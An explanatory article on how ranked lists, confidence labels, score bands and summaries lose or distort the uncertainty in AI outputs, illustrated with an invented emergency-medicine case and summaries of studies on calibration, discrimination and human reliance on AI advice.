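# How Ranking, Confidence Indicators and Summaries Change the Uncertainty People See in AI Outputs

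## How uncertainty passes from an AI system to a reader

Many AI systems attach a degree of uncertainty to their outputs. A diagnostic program may assign a probability to each of several diseases, and a language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next. The person who has to act on the output seldom sees those numbers, and usually sees a ranked list, a confidence label, a highlighted passage or a short summary instead. Each of these forms conveys only part of the uncertainty, and a screen can omit nearly all of it even when every statement on it is true.

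The source is the model output or document before any person or program ranked, labelled, shortened or rewrote it. The display is what appears on the screen, and the reader is the person who sees the display and uses it to make a judgment or decision. Anyone can check what a display contains by comparing it with the source, but checking what readers believe after seeing it requires testing it with readers.

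Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey of software built on large language models (LLMs), divide the path from system to reader into stages. Estimation produces a measure of uncertainty, calibration adjusts it to match how often the system is right, and communication puts it into a form that a person can interpret. They focus on what happens to the measure between those stages, as it passes from one component or person to the next. They conclude that what the measure means is often lost before its value becomes wrong. For instance, someone may take a score for one retrieved passage as a judgment of the whole answer, even though the score itself hasn't changed.

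### One patient, three displays

In an invented case, a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath and has exactly one of three conditions. From the patient's record, an AI system gives pneumonia a probability of 46%, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung) 41% and heart failure 13%. These numbers are the source of what the reader later sees. Pneumonia is slightly more likely than pulmonary embolism, but there is still a 54% chance that the patient does not have it.

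A ranked list would show pneumonia first, embolism second and heart failure third. It keeps every candidate and their order but removes the differences between their probabilities. Probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3% would produce the same list, so the doctor can see that embolism came second but not whether it was a close second.

A label reading "Most likely: pneumonia" is true, but it omits the probabilities and the other candidates, such as embolism. Adding a score band such as "medium confidence" would give a rough probability for pneumonia but still leave out embolism. A prediction set, which is a set of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, could include embolism without giving its probability.

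The summary "consistent with pneumonia" hides more of the uncertainty than "most likely", because it does not imply that there were other candidates. In loose usage the phrase is correct, since the findings fit pneumonia, though they fit embolism almost as well. But some radiologists have given it a fixed meaning. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* (Horvat, Moraes and colleagues, 2026) describes a vocabulary on which a Brazilian panel agreed, made up of 27 radiologists, cancer specialists, surgeons and a patient representative. "Consistent with" stands for a probability above 90%, "suggestive of" for about 75%, "possible" for about 50% and "less likely" for under 25%. On that scale, pneumonia at 46% and embolism at 41% are both only "possible". The scale covers cancer imaging, and nobody in an emergency department has to use it. Doctors who have not adopted a common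 scale differ widely over what such terms mean, according to the survey *Communication in radiology*, so two readers can take quite different probabilities from the same phrase. Shortening the summary again might remove the hedge too and leave only "pneumonia".

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, touches on when a program can show a single answer. The agency does not intend to enforce its device requirements on certain programs, including one that gives doctors a list of possible diagnoses. That program may show just one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". An embolism at 41% would not qualify to be shown alone, because the alternatives are still far too likely.

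### When the loss matters

Suppose the doctor can order a CT scan that finds every embolism. The scan counts as a loss of 1 and a missed embolism as a loss of 10, on a scale that combines money, delay and harm to the patient. This example leaves out the loss from treating an embolism that the scan finds. If the probability of embolism is *p*, the average loss is 10*p* without the scan and 1 with it. The two are equal at *p* = 0.10, so the scan is worth ordering whenever the probability of embolism is above 10%.

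When the probability of embolism is 41%, going without the scan has an expected loss of 4.1, which is 3.1 more than having it. A doctor who sees only the summary might take "consistent with" to mean about 90%, which leaves 10% for everything else, and put embolism at 5%. Going without the scan then seems to have an expected loss of 0.5, less than the scan's 1, so the doctor skips it. The doctor's reasoning is sound, but the probability used is too low by a factor of eight, and if the source was right, the patient's expected loss is 4.1.

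By the same calculation, lost information does no harm when the source's probability and the reader's fall on the same side of 10%. A doctor who guesses 20%, less than half the true figure, still orders the scan. If the two probabilities fall on opposite sides, the decision changes, and the damage depends on how far the source's probability is from 10%. When the source gives a 12% chance of embolism and the doctor believes 8%, skipping the scan has an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 1 for scanning, so the error adds only 0.2. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the loss from a missed embolism were only 2, scanning would be the better choice only above 50%, and a doctor who believed 5% would make the same choice as one who believed 41%. A display can therefore be called precise enough only for particular decisions.

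Medicine has a standard version of this reasoning, the "decision threshold model", which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* traces to Pauker and colleagues in 1980. It has two thresholds, while the invented case has one. If the probability of disease is below the test threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. If it is above the treatment threshold, the doctor treats without testing, and in between, the doctor tests. The thresholds depend on the harms on each side. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable because delay can kill, with a suspicious lung lesion, where doctors want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy.

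In practice, the threshold for testing for embolism is usually low because a missed case can be fatal, according to *Diagnostic management of acute pulmonary embolism*. The scan has drawbacks, including radiation, reactions to the contrast agent, possible kidney damage and the discovery of small clots that may not matter. Doctors can also take simpler steps first, using a scoring rule and a blood test called D-dimer, so they have more options than scanning or doing nothing.

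A display can change the uncertainty a reader sees without changing the recommendation. All three displays put pneumonia first, as the source did, but they changed the uncertainty that the scan depended on. The reverse can also happen. If a display sorted the diseases by danger, with embolism on top, and printed 41%, 46% and 13% beside them, the first item would change but no information would be lost. A check that looked only at whether the top diagnosis matched the source would accept the summary and reject the danger-sorted list, even though the list preserves the uncertainty that matters for this patient.

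The 5% is an assumption about one doctor. The summary's wording makes a low estimate easy to reach but does not determine it, so a colleague who missed an embolism last winter might read the same summary, keep the probability at 30% and order the scan.

### Calibration and discrimination

So far we have assumed that the source's 41% is correct. Whether it is depends on the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the system is well calibrated, about 41 in every 100 patients to whom it gives a 41% chance of embolism should have one. A system is perfectly calibrated if P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every *p*. Nobody can check calibration on a single patient, who either has an embolism or does not.

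A common summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied it to neural networks and credited it to Naeini and colleagues (2015). The method sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as

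$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\bigr|$$

where *n* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins, |*B_m*| the number of answers in bin *m*, and *acc* and *conf* the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 90%, and 35 of those (70%) are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 60%, and 30 of those (60%) are right, so the gap is zero. The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

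The 0.10 figure doesn't show that all the error is in the answers that looked safest, which a reader is least likely to double-check. The 2017 paper also describes maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, which is 0.20 here. The expected error also doesn't show whether the system was overconfident or underconfident. If 40 of the 90% answers and 35 of the 60% answers had been right, the system would have been overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and the expected error would still have been 0.10.

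When a decision depends on a threshold, it matters a lot whether the system's estimates are too high or too low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that miscalibration can lead to systematic over- or undertreatment. If a system reports an 8% risk for a group of patients of whom 15% have an embolism, a doctor who uses a 10% threshold for scanning will scan none of them.

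Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the numbers are calibrated. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

A system can be calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones at all. Suppose it answers 100 questions, attaches 65% confidence to every answer, and gets 65 right. Its expected calibration error is zero, but its AUC is only 0.5 because right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. A reader learns how often the system fails but not which answers to check. The first system, with its error of 0.10, has a slightly higher AUC of about 0.55.

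A system can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model whose scores are just above one half for every positive case and just below it for every negative one. A system that gave 51% confidence to all its right answers and 49% to all its wrong ones would have a calibration error of 0.49. An engineer could fix this by changing the scores to 100% and 0%, which would leave the AUC unchanged because the order would stay the same. No such adjustment would help the system that attaches 65% to everything tell right answers from wrong ones. When discrimination is weak, showing only reliable answers also means discarding many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a language model that is wrong 25% of the time and would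 have to discard more than half of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%.

### Confidence in the model, on the display and in the reader

The word "confidence" can refer to at least three quantities. The first is the model's internal probability, which ordinary users don't see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) calculate it for multiple-choice questions by taking the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D and rescaling them to add up to one. For short answers, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "true".

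Expressed confidence is the certainty about a claim that is stated or implied by a display's numbers, labels or words. Perceived confidence is how likely the reader thinks the claim is to be true after seeing the display. Steyvers and colleagues call this "human confidence" and use a toy case to show how far it can differ from the model's own confidence. The model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, a person who sees only the model's explanation puts it at 0.95, and the answer is wrong. For the breathless patient, the internal probability of pneumonia is 46%, the expressed confidence is over 90% if the summary follows the cancer-imaging vocabulary, and the perceived confidence is how likely the doctor thinks pneumonia is after reading the summary.

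Calibration and discrimination can be measured for readers as well as models, by collecting readers' estimates over many answers. Steyvers and colleagues use the terms calibration gap and discrimination gap for how far readers fall short of the model on these measures. Errors at different stages can add up or cancel out, and passing on a source's numbers faithfully is useful only to the extent that the numbers are accurate. If a display shows 90% for answers that are right 70% of the time, a sceptical reader who lowers every estimate to 70% will be well calibrated on those answers, while a reader who trusts the display will be overconfident by 20 percentage points.

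### Relying on advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as observable behaviour. A doctor may distrust a program but follow it anyway because patients are waiting. Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

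Counting final decisions can mislead, because people and machines sometimes agree by coincidence. Suppose the patient does have an embolism. One doctor suspected it, saw "consistent with pneumonia" and dropped the idea. Another had settled on pneumonia before looking at the screen. Both wrongly agree with the system, so the traditional count records two cases of over-reliance, though the display changed only one doctor's mind. Raees and Papangelis describe an alternative, used in 10 of their 22 studies, that counts only cases in which either the person's first judgment or the advice was right, but not both. It measures how often people switch to right advice after a wrong start, and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice. To use it, researchers have to record a decision before the advice appears.

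*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises a deeper objection to grading reliance by outcome. Two cases can look identical to the person deciding, yet under the usual definition it is appropriate to accept the advice in one and inappropriate in the other. The paper argues for a "strategy-graded" definition, under which reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person would alone. The objection is strong for any single case. At a 41% probability of embolism, most scans will find none, but ordering them is still correct. Over many cases, the outcome count remains useful because it shows how much harm followed from the advice, but it cannot alone show that a reader reasoned badly.

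Automation bias is the tendency to follow AI advice when it is wrong. FDA guidance distinguishes errors of commission (following incorrect advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because nothing prompted it), and adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent. Giving antibiotics for a pneumonia that the patient does not have would be an error of commission. The skipped scan looks like an error of omission, since the summary never mentioned embolism. But a doctor who reasons carefully from a summary that left out a 41% risk will skip the same scan as a doctor who defers too readily to software. Training might help the doctor who defers too readily, but the careful one needs a different display.

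## Displayed confidence that matches or misstates accuracy

A confidence indicator is a number or label beside an AI system's answer that shows how likely the answer is to be right. It is the most direct way to show a reader uncertainty, but it can be wrong, and most early experiments did not test that possibility. One early study, by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), found that showing a model's confidence helped people match their trust to the model's performance, but did not by itself improve the decisions that people and model reached together (summarised in Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*). Later experiments deliberately made the indicator right or wrong and recorded how people used it.

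### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

In a 2026 conference paper, *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer, then saw advice from a simulated AI system, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which made it more accurate than people working alone, who solved only about 26% of the puzzles in a pilot study.

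Fregosi and colleagues called the confidence on a puzzle calibrated if the advice was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (8 puzzles), and miscalibrated if the advice was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence (7 puzzles). The other 5 puzzles had advice labelled medium confidence. After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

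The researchers also measured two opposite errors, automation bias, which is following wrong advice after starting with the right answer, and conservatism bias, which is rejecting right advice after starting with a wrong answer. Each measure is an odds ratio that compares the harmful response with the helpful one, so a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated | High confidence | Medium | Low confidence |
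|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance (share of cases) | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Automation bias (odds ratio) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Conservatism bias (odds ratio) | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |
| Rated usefulness (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.87 |

The two rows on bias show that people accept advice more readily when it has a high-confidence label, but they don't show that miscalibration has a further effect. Automation bias can only occur when the advice is wrong, and wrong advice counts as miscalibrated exactly when it is labelled "high". The figures 0.46 and 0.14 therefore each appear twice, under different headings. Conservatism bias can only occur when the advice is right, and correct advice counts as miscalibrated exactly when it is labelled "low". The small differences in that row probably arise because the formula computes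 odds over the whole group of puzzles, and the groups differ in their other members.

In this experiment, rejecting good advice hurt accuracy more than accepting bad advice did. People who started with the right answer kept it more often than not, even when wrong advice came with high confidence. But people who started with a wrong answer usually stuck to it when right advice came with low confidence. If the participants were about as good at the puzzles as the pilot group, accepting every piece of advice would have raised their accuracy from 26% to 50%.

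### What counts as calibrated

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. If a system gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and gets 80 right, it is perfectly calibrated. But if 80% counts as high confidence, the 20 wrong answers would count as miscalibrated under the puzzle study's rule. Even a calibrated system will get some high-confidence answers wrong unless its confidence is 100%.

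The rule is closer to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Fregosi and colleagues nearly say this when they equate miscalibration with poor "metacognitive sensitivity", psychologists' term for weak discrimination. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) treats calibration and discrimination as separate properties, since a system can do well on one and badly on the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that engineers can often improve calibration after training with methods such as Platt scaling, which fits a curve relating the system's raw scores to how often it was right. A designer who rescaled a system's scores because of the 20-point gain would be correcting a property that the experiment did not vary.

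All 184 people in the study used the same system, and its high and low confidence labels matched the correctness of the advice on 8 of 15 puzzles, hardly better than chance. The study therefore compares puzzles where the labels happened to match with puzzles where they did not, rather than a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one.

Part of the gain comes from sorting the puzzles this way. A hypothetical reader might solve 26% of puzzles alone, accept all high-confidence advice and ignore all low-confidence advice. If half the advice is right on both the calibrated and the miscalibrated puzzles, this reader's accuracy on the calibrated puzzles rises from 26% to 100% where the advice is right and stays at 26% where it is wrong, an average gain of 37 points. On the miscalibrated puzzles, it stays at 26% where the advice is right and falls to zero where it is wrong, an average loss of 13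 points. The reader follows the same rule on both sets, so the 50-point gap comes from sorting the puzzles by whether the rule would work.

A reader who ignored the labels and accepted everything would gain 24 points in both groups. The gap that Fregosi and colleagues observed is therefore evidence that people respond to confidence labels, but it is a poor measure of how much a better calibrated system would help them.

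The researchers acknowledge that everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice. If the 8 calibrated puzzles differed from the 7 miscalibrated ones in some other way, such as how convincing the wrong answers looked, the study could not separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the labels. The confidence interval is narrow because of the number of people and responses, and it gives little indication of whether another 15 puzzles would produce the same result.

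Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness, because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09). A simpler explanation is that participants could sometimes see that an answer was wrong, and were unimpressed when it was labeled high confidence. The label itself affected ratings much more than whether it matched correctness (2.48 for high confidence against 1.87 for low).

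### Whether readers notice, and what happens when someone tells them

Two online experiments with 252 people compared whole AI systems that differed in stated confidence but not in accuracy. Participants guessed whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's guess, with its confidence as a percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar, and gave a final answer. People alone got about 65% of the photographs right. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Individual confidence scores stayed within 15 points of the group's average. The first and third groups therefore saw miscalibrated confidence, which was too low on average for the first and too high for the third.

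In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers, then judged whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They usually could not tell, and tended to assume that its stated confidence was accurate. On 30 further photographs, people with the overconfident AI switched to wrong advice more often than people with the calibrated AI, and people with the underconfident AI passed up correct advice more often. Both groups gained less accuracy from the AI than the calibrated group did.

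Anyone would have struggled to do better at spotting the problem. Without the right answers, participants could only compare the AI's guesses with their own. Even with the answers, ten photographs would have been too few to reveal a gap of 10 points, because a perfectly calibrated AI that always stated 80% confidence would get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

The second experiment gave another 126 people the missing information. A message before the practice photographs stated whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and participants then learned the right answer after each photograph and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. Most of them could now recognise the miscalibration, but their final decisions got no better. People who knew that their AI was overconfident accepted less wrong advice than the uninformed group had, but they also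 rejected more right advice. They failed to switch to a correct AI answer 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the uninformed group. Both rates are high partly because they seem to include people who had already picked the right city and had nothing to switch. With the AI's help, accuracy rose by 8.0 points for people who knew that their AI was overconfident, compared with 12.5 points for those who knew that theirs was well calibrated.

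People who were warned that the AI was underconfident gained only 7.0 points and trusted its predictions less than the group with the calibrated AI did, although both AIs were right 70% of the time. This is surprising because an underconfident AI is right more often than its stated confidence suggests, so the warning should have encouraged people to rely on it. They seem to have taken the inaccurate confidence levels as a sign that the AI was also worse at judging photographs.

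The message's wording may have contributed. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the one participants faced. Telling participants to subtract ten points might have worked better than a general warning, but the experiment did not test this.

### Learning from feedback

People can correct for a misleading indicator if they see enough outcomes. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people one-second animations of coloured dots, each followed by an AI's judgment of which colour had more dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants then said whether the AI was right, and found out immediately. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four patterns of confidence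 over 50 trials.

| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard one. Those with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers as right, but only 19% in the last ten trials. The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants didn't meet the researchers' criterion for learning it well, which was more than 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

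Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how a displayed confidence *c* becomes a perceived confidence *v*:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust in the AI and *w* is their sensitivity to the score. If *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, the person takes every score at face value. The model's estimates for a typical newcomer were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so a displayed 50% feels like 65% and a displayed 90% feels like 89%. After each trial, the person compares *v* with what happened and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the error, so a confident mistake lowers baseline trust a great deal and an expected outcome changes little.

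After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. People now treated a displayed 50% as 13% and a displayed 90% as 99%. The score at which they thought the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong rose from about 30% to about 66%, most of the way to the ideal cut-off of 75%. In the reversed group, people who learned the pattern ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so a higher score made them trust an answer less. Those who didn't learn it ended at 0.01, meaning they had stopped using the score.

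Feedback may partly explain why people adapted in the dots task but not when judging photographs. In the dots task, only feedback could show participants what the scores meant. But participants in the second photograph experiment also had feedback on their ten practice trials, so it can't be the whole explanation. Ten trials may have been too few. Even in the dots task, people with the overconfident AI averaged only 55% over their first ten trials, not much better than guessing.

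In the dots task, the AI's confidence scores also differed so much between right and wrong answers that an ideal observer could have classified 97% of the answers correctly. The overconfident AI was therefore badly calibrated but discriminated almost perfectly, and a participant only had to find the right cut-off. Li and Steyvers also point out that participants could not judge the dots for themselves. Someone identifying a city has to weigh the AI's score against personal knowledge, which is harder than judging the score alone. The two photograph experiments come closest to a direct test of feedback, because they used the same task and the same levels of AI accuracy and confidence, and differed only in the practice phase. But the second experiment added both feedback and an outright statement of the AI's calibration, so it cannot isolate the effect of feedback. It also does not show whether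 50 trials with feedback would have helped people judging photographs as much as they helped people in the dots task.

When readers have other evidence, they may also pay less attention to the score. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, confidence did not strongly predict whether people changed their answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This limits how far the results from the puzzle and dot tasks apply, because people in those tasks had little besides the label or score to go on.

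### Repairing the numbers

Nizri and colleagues tested whether correcting a model's miscalibrated confidence before people see it changes what they do. In one experiment, 150 people saw a model's probability of rain for each of 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the model's probability of repayment. Calibration reduced the model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

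Trust ratings did not differ significantly between people who saw calibrated numbers and those who saw uncalibrated ones, and neither did the correlation between the model's predictions and people's own choices. Each version had only 30 or 35 participants, so the study could have missed a small effect.

Correlation is also a poor way to detect the benefits of calibration. It measures whether people cancel more readily on days with a higher forecast, and it stays the same if every forecast is 10 points too high. Calibration matters most when it moves a probability across the threshold at which a person would act differently, as with the emergency doctor who would order a scan at 10%. A couple might move their wedding indoors only if the chance of rain was at least 30%. Correcting the forecast from 35% to 25% would then change their decision, but the correlation over many days might barely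 change.

Nizri and colleagues went on to correct for the reader as well as the model. Their starting point is prospect theory, an account of how people make choices under risk, according to which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The theory describes the perceived weight of a probability *p* as

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

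Under the formula, with γ = 0.71, a value from an earlier survey of Americans, people treat a displayed 90% as about 79%. The researchers therefore used an approximate inverse of the formula to display more extreme numbers, so that a calibrated 80% would appear as about 94%. In both experiments, people's choices followed the predictions more closely with these numbers than with the calibrated or uncalibrated ones, but their trust ratings still did not change.

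The corrected display is deliberately miscalibrated so that the reader will perceive the probability accurately. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported in 2022 that making an AI appear more confident than it is can improve people's accuracy, but Fregosi and colleagues warn that the same tactic could worsen both automation and conservatism bias when the stakes are high. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials, so regular users who see outcomes may do the same, and the designer would then have to exaggerate further. A second reader, or a program, can also use a calibrated probability without knowing about any adjustment.

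### When people respond too little

Readers can give an AI's confidence too little weight even when it is well calibrated. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each of 30 statements, participants saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, could search the web, and then entered their own probability. The researchers explained that the AI was calibrated, checked that participants understood this, paid them for accuracy and revealed the right answer each time.

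Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have achieved alone, but how they compared with the AI varied widely with the probability it gave. When the AI put the probability of truth at 50%, which gave no guidance, participants were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had simply accepted its answer. Even with feedback after every statement, they didn't respond enough to the AI's probabilities.

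People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when the AI gave it 50%. This is reasonable in itself, because there is less to gain from checking an answer that is almost certainly right, but it becomes harmful when people look less closely and then overrule the AI anyway. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort did little overall damage to the quality of people's own information, and that the effect was clearest for statements the AI rated as probably false.

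Most of the shortfall came from overconfidence. Statements that participants called certainly false were true 29% of the time, and those they called certainly true were false 16% of the time. To separate overconfidence from distrust of the AI, the researchers estimated how good participants' own information was from judgments people had made without AI help. They then compared how participants combined that information with the AI's probability to how an ideal reasoner would have. Correcting participants' excessive faith in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI.

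A simplified version of the estimates shows roughly how this happens. It treats a person's conclusion as a weighted sum of two pieces of evidence, each converted to log odds. If the two pieces were independent, an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1, but participants gave the AI's probability a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6. Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, a person's own information makes a statement 30% likely to be true, and the AI's probability is 80%. The ideal reasoner would conclude that the statement has a 63% chance of being true. With the participants' weights, the result is 44%, and the person marks the statement false.

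Professionals may fail for a different reason. In an earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal and other co-authors, the weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologist's own information. The radiologists gave their own evidence about the right weight but gave the AI too little. In the example above, they would also reach the wrong conclusion, at 41%. A display that helped fact-checkers see the limits of their own knowledge might therefore do little for radiologists, who would need a reason to give the AI's number more weight.

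In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence that the AI displayed. An overconfident AI could therefore affect how much weight people give to their own judgment, as well as how they view its advice.

In both studies, people moved part of the way towards confident advice. This habit can produce both the fact-checkers' excessive caution and the puzzle solvers' mistakes with high-confidence labels. Any response to the puzzle labels was too strong because they carried almost no information, whereas a partial response to the fact-checking probabilities was too weak because they were reliable. The same person could therefore seem too trusting or too sceptical in an experiment, depending on how reliable the indicator is.

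Agarwal and colleagues used their results to design ways of dividing the work between people and the AI, and tested five of them on new participants. Accuracy was 72.3% when people saw every AI probability and 68.9% when they saw none. Showing only three possible values did as well as showing the full range, at 72.5%. The most accurate design, at 74.9%, let the AI decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and showed people its probability in the remaining cases. Hiding the probability in those cases gave 74.7%, so showing it added almost nothing.

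When an AI is more accurate, people lose more accuracy by giving its probabilities too little weight. The researchers replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and calculated how accurate people would be if they reacted to each probability as before. On its own, Sol with web access is right on 86.4% of the statements. People who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would be right on 83.0%. The calculation assumes that readers would treat a stronger model's 90% just as they treated GPT-4o's, but they might well give it more weight after seeing the stronger model succeed for a few months.

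## Labels and score bands in place of probabilities

Many systems calculate a probability but display only the band it falls into, as a word, a colour or a score out of ten. A designer chooses where each band begins and ends. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk assessment in criminal justice, describes a tool that might call any risk from 50% to 99% "high". A judge who sees only the label cannot tell a defendant at 50% from one at 99%, but sees different labels for defendants at 49% and 50%, even though that gap may well be smaller than the tool's error.

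Some labels show how a person's risk compares with other people's, but readers can mistake them for the size of the risk. *Forks Over Knives* warns that such labels mislead when an event is rare, and gives the example of a 4.9% rate of failing to appear in court. A defendant with twice that risk might well be labelled "high" but would still turn up about nine times out of ten. Scores out of ten often work this way too. If they are deciles, the tenth of people with the highest risk get a 10, however low their probabilities are.

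A designer can also show a label and a probability together. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, gave schools a low, moderate or high risk category for each student along with an estimated probability of graduating on time, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

### When a band changes the decision

In the emergency department example, a scan counts as a loss of 1 and a missed embolism as a loss of 10, so a scan is worth ordering when the risk of embolism is above 10%. Suppose the screen shows only "Low", and half the patients in that band have a 4% risk and half have a 30% risk, for an average of 17%. A doctor who knows that average expects a loss of 1.7 per patient without the scan and 1 with it, so the doctor scans everyone in the band.

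With exact numbers, the doctor would scan only the patients at 30%. The expected loss would be 1 for each of them and 0.4 for each patient at 4%, an average of 0.7. Using the band therefore adds 0.3 per patient. In a group of 100, it leads to 50 extra scans, which find two embolisms the doctor would otherwise miss.

The band does harm because the doctor's threshold lies inside it. With a threshold of 50% the doctor would scan neither group, and with one of 2% the doctor would scan both, so exact numbers would change nothing. The lowest expected loss a doctor can achieve at risk *p* is

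$$L(p) = \min(1,\ 10p)$$

This rises in a straight line until *p* reaches 10% and is flat after that. Averaging two risks on the same side of 10% loses nothing, but averaging 4% and 30% does lose something because they are on opposite sides. A band with equal numbers of patients at 9% and 11% would add only 0.05 per patient, because both risks are close to the threshold.

Moving the cutoff to 10% would solve the problem for this scan, but not for every decision. A doctor might start treatment before the scan only if the risk is at least 50%, but patients at 30% and 90% would now both be labelled "High".

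So far the doctor has known the average risk in the band. Someone who took "Low" to mean about 4% would skip every scan, at an average cost of 1.7. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, separate the two errors at work here. One is the variation in risk that a label hides, and the other comes from attaching the wrong risk to the label. They show that the extra squared error from using a label in place of the full prediction is the sum of the two:

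$$\text{extra error} = E[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid C)] + E[(g(C) - T)^2]$$

Here *S* is the risk from the full prediction, *C* is the label, *g(C)* is the actual rate of the outcome among people with that label, and *T* is the rate the reader assumes. In the "Low" band, both terms equal 0.13², or 0.0169. Printing "17% on average" beside the label removes the second term and cuts the doctor's loss from 1.7 to 1. Only more detailed information about each patient can reduce the loss to 0.7.

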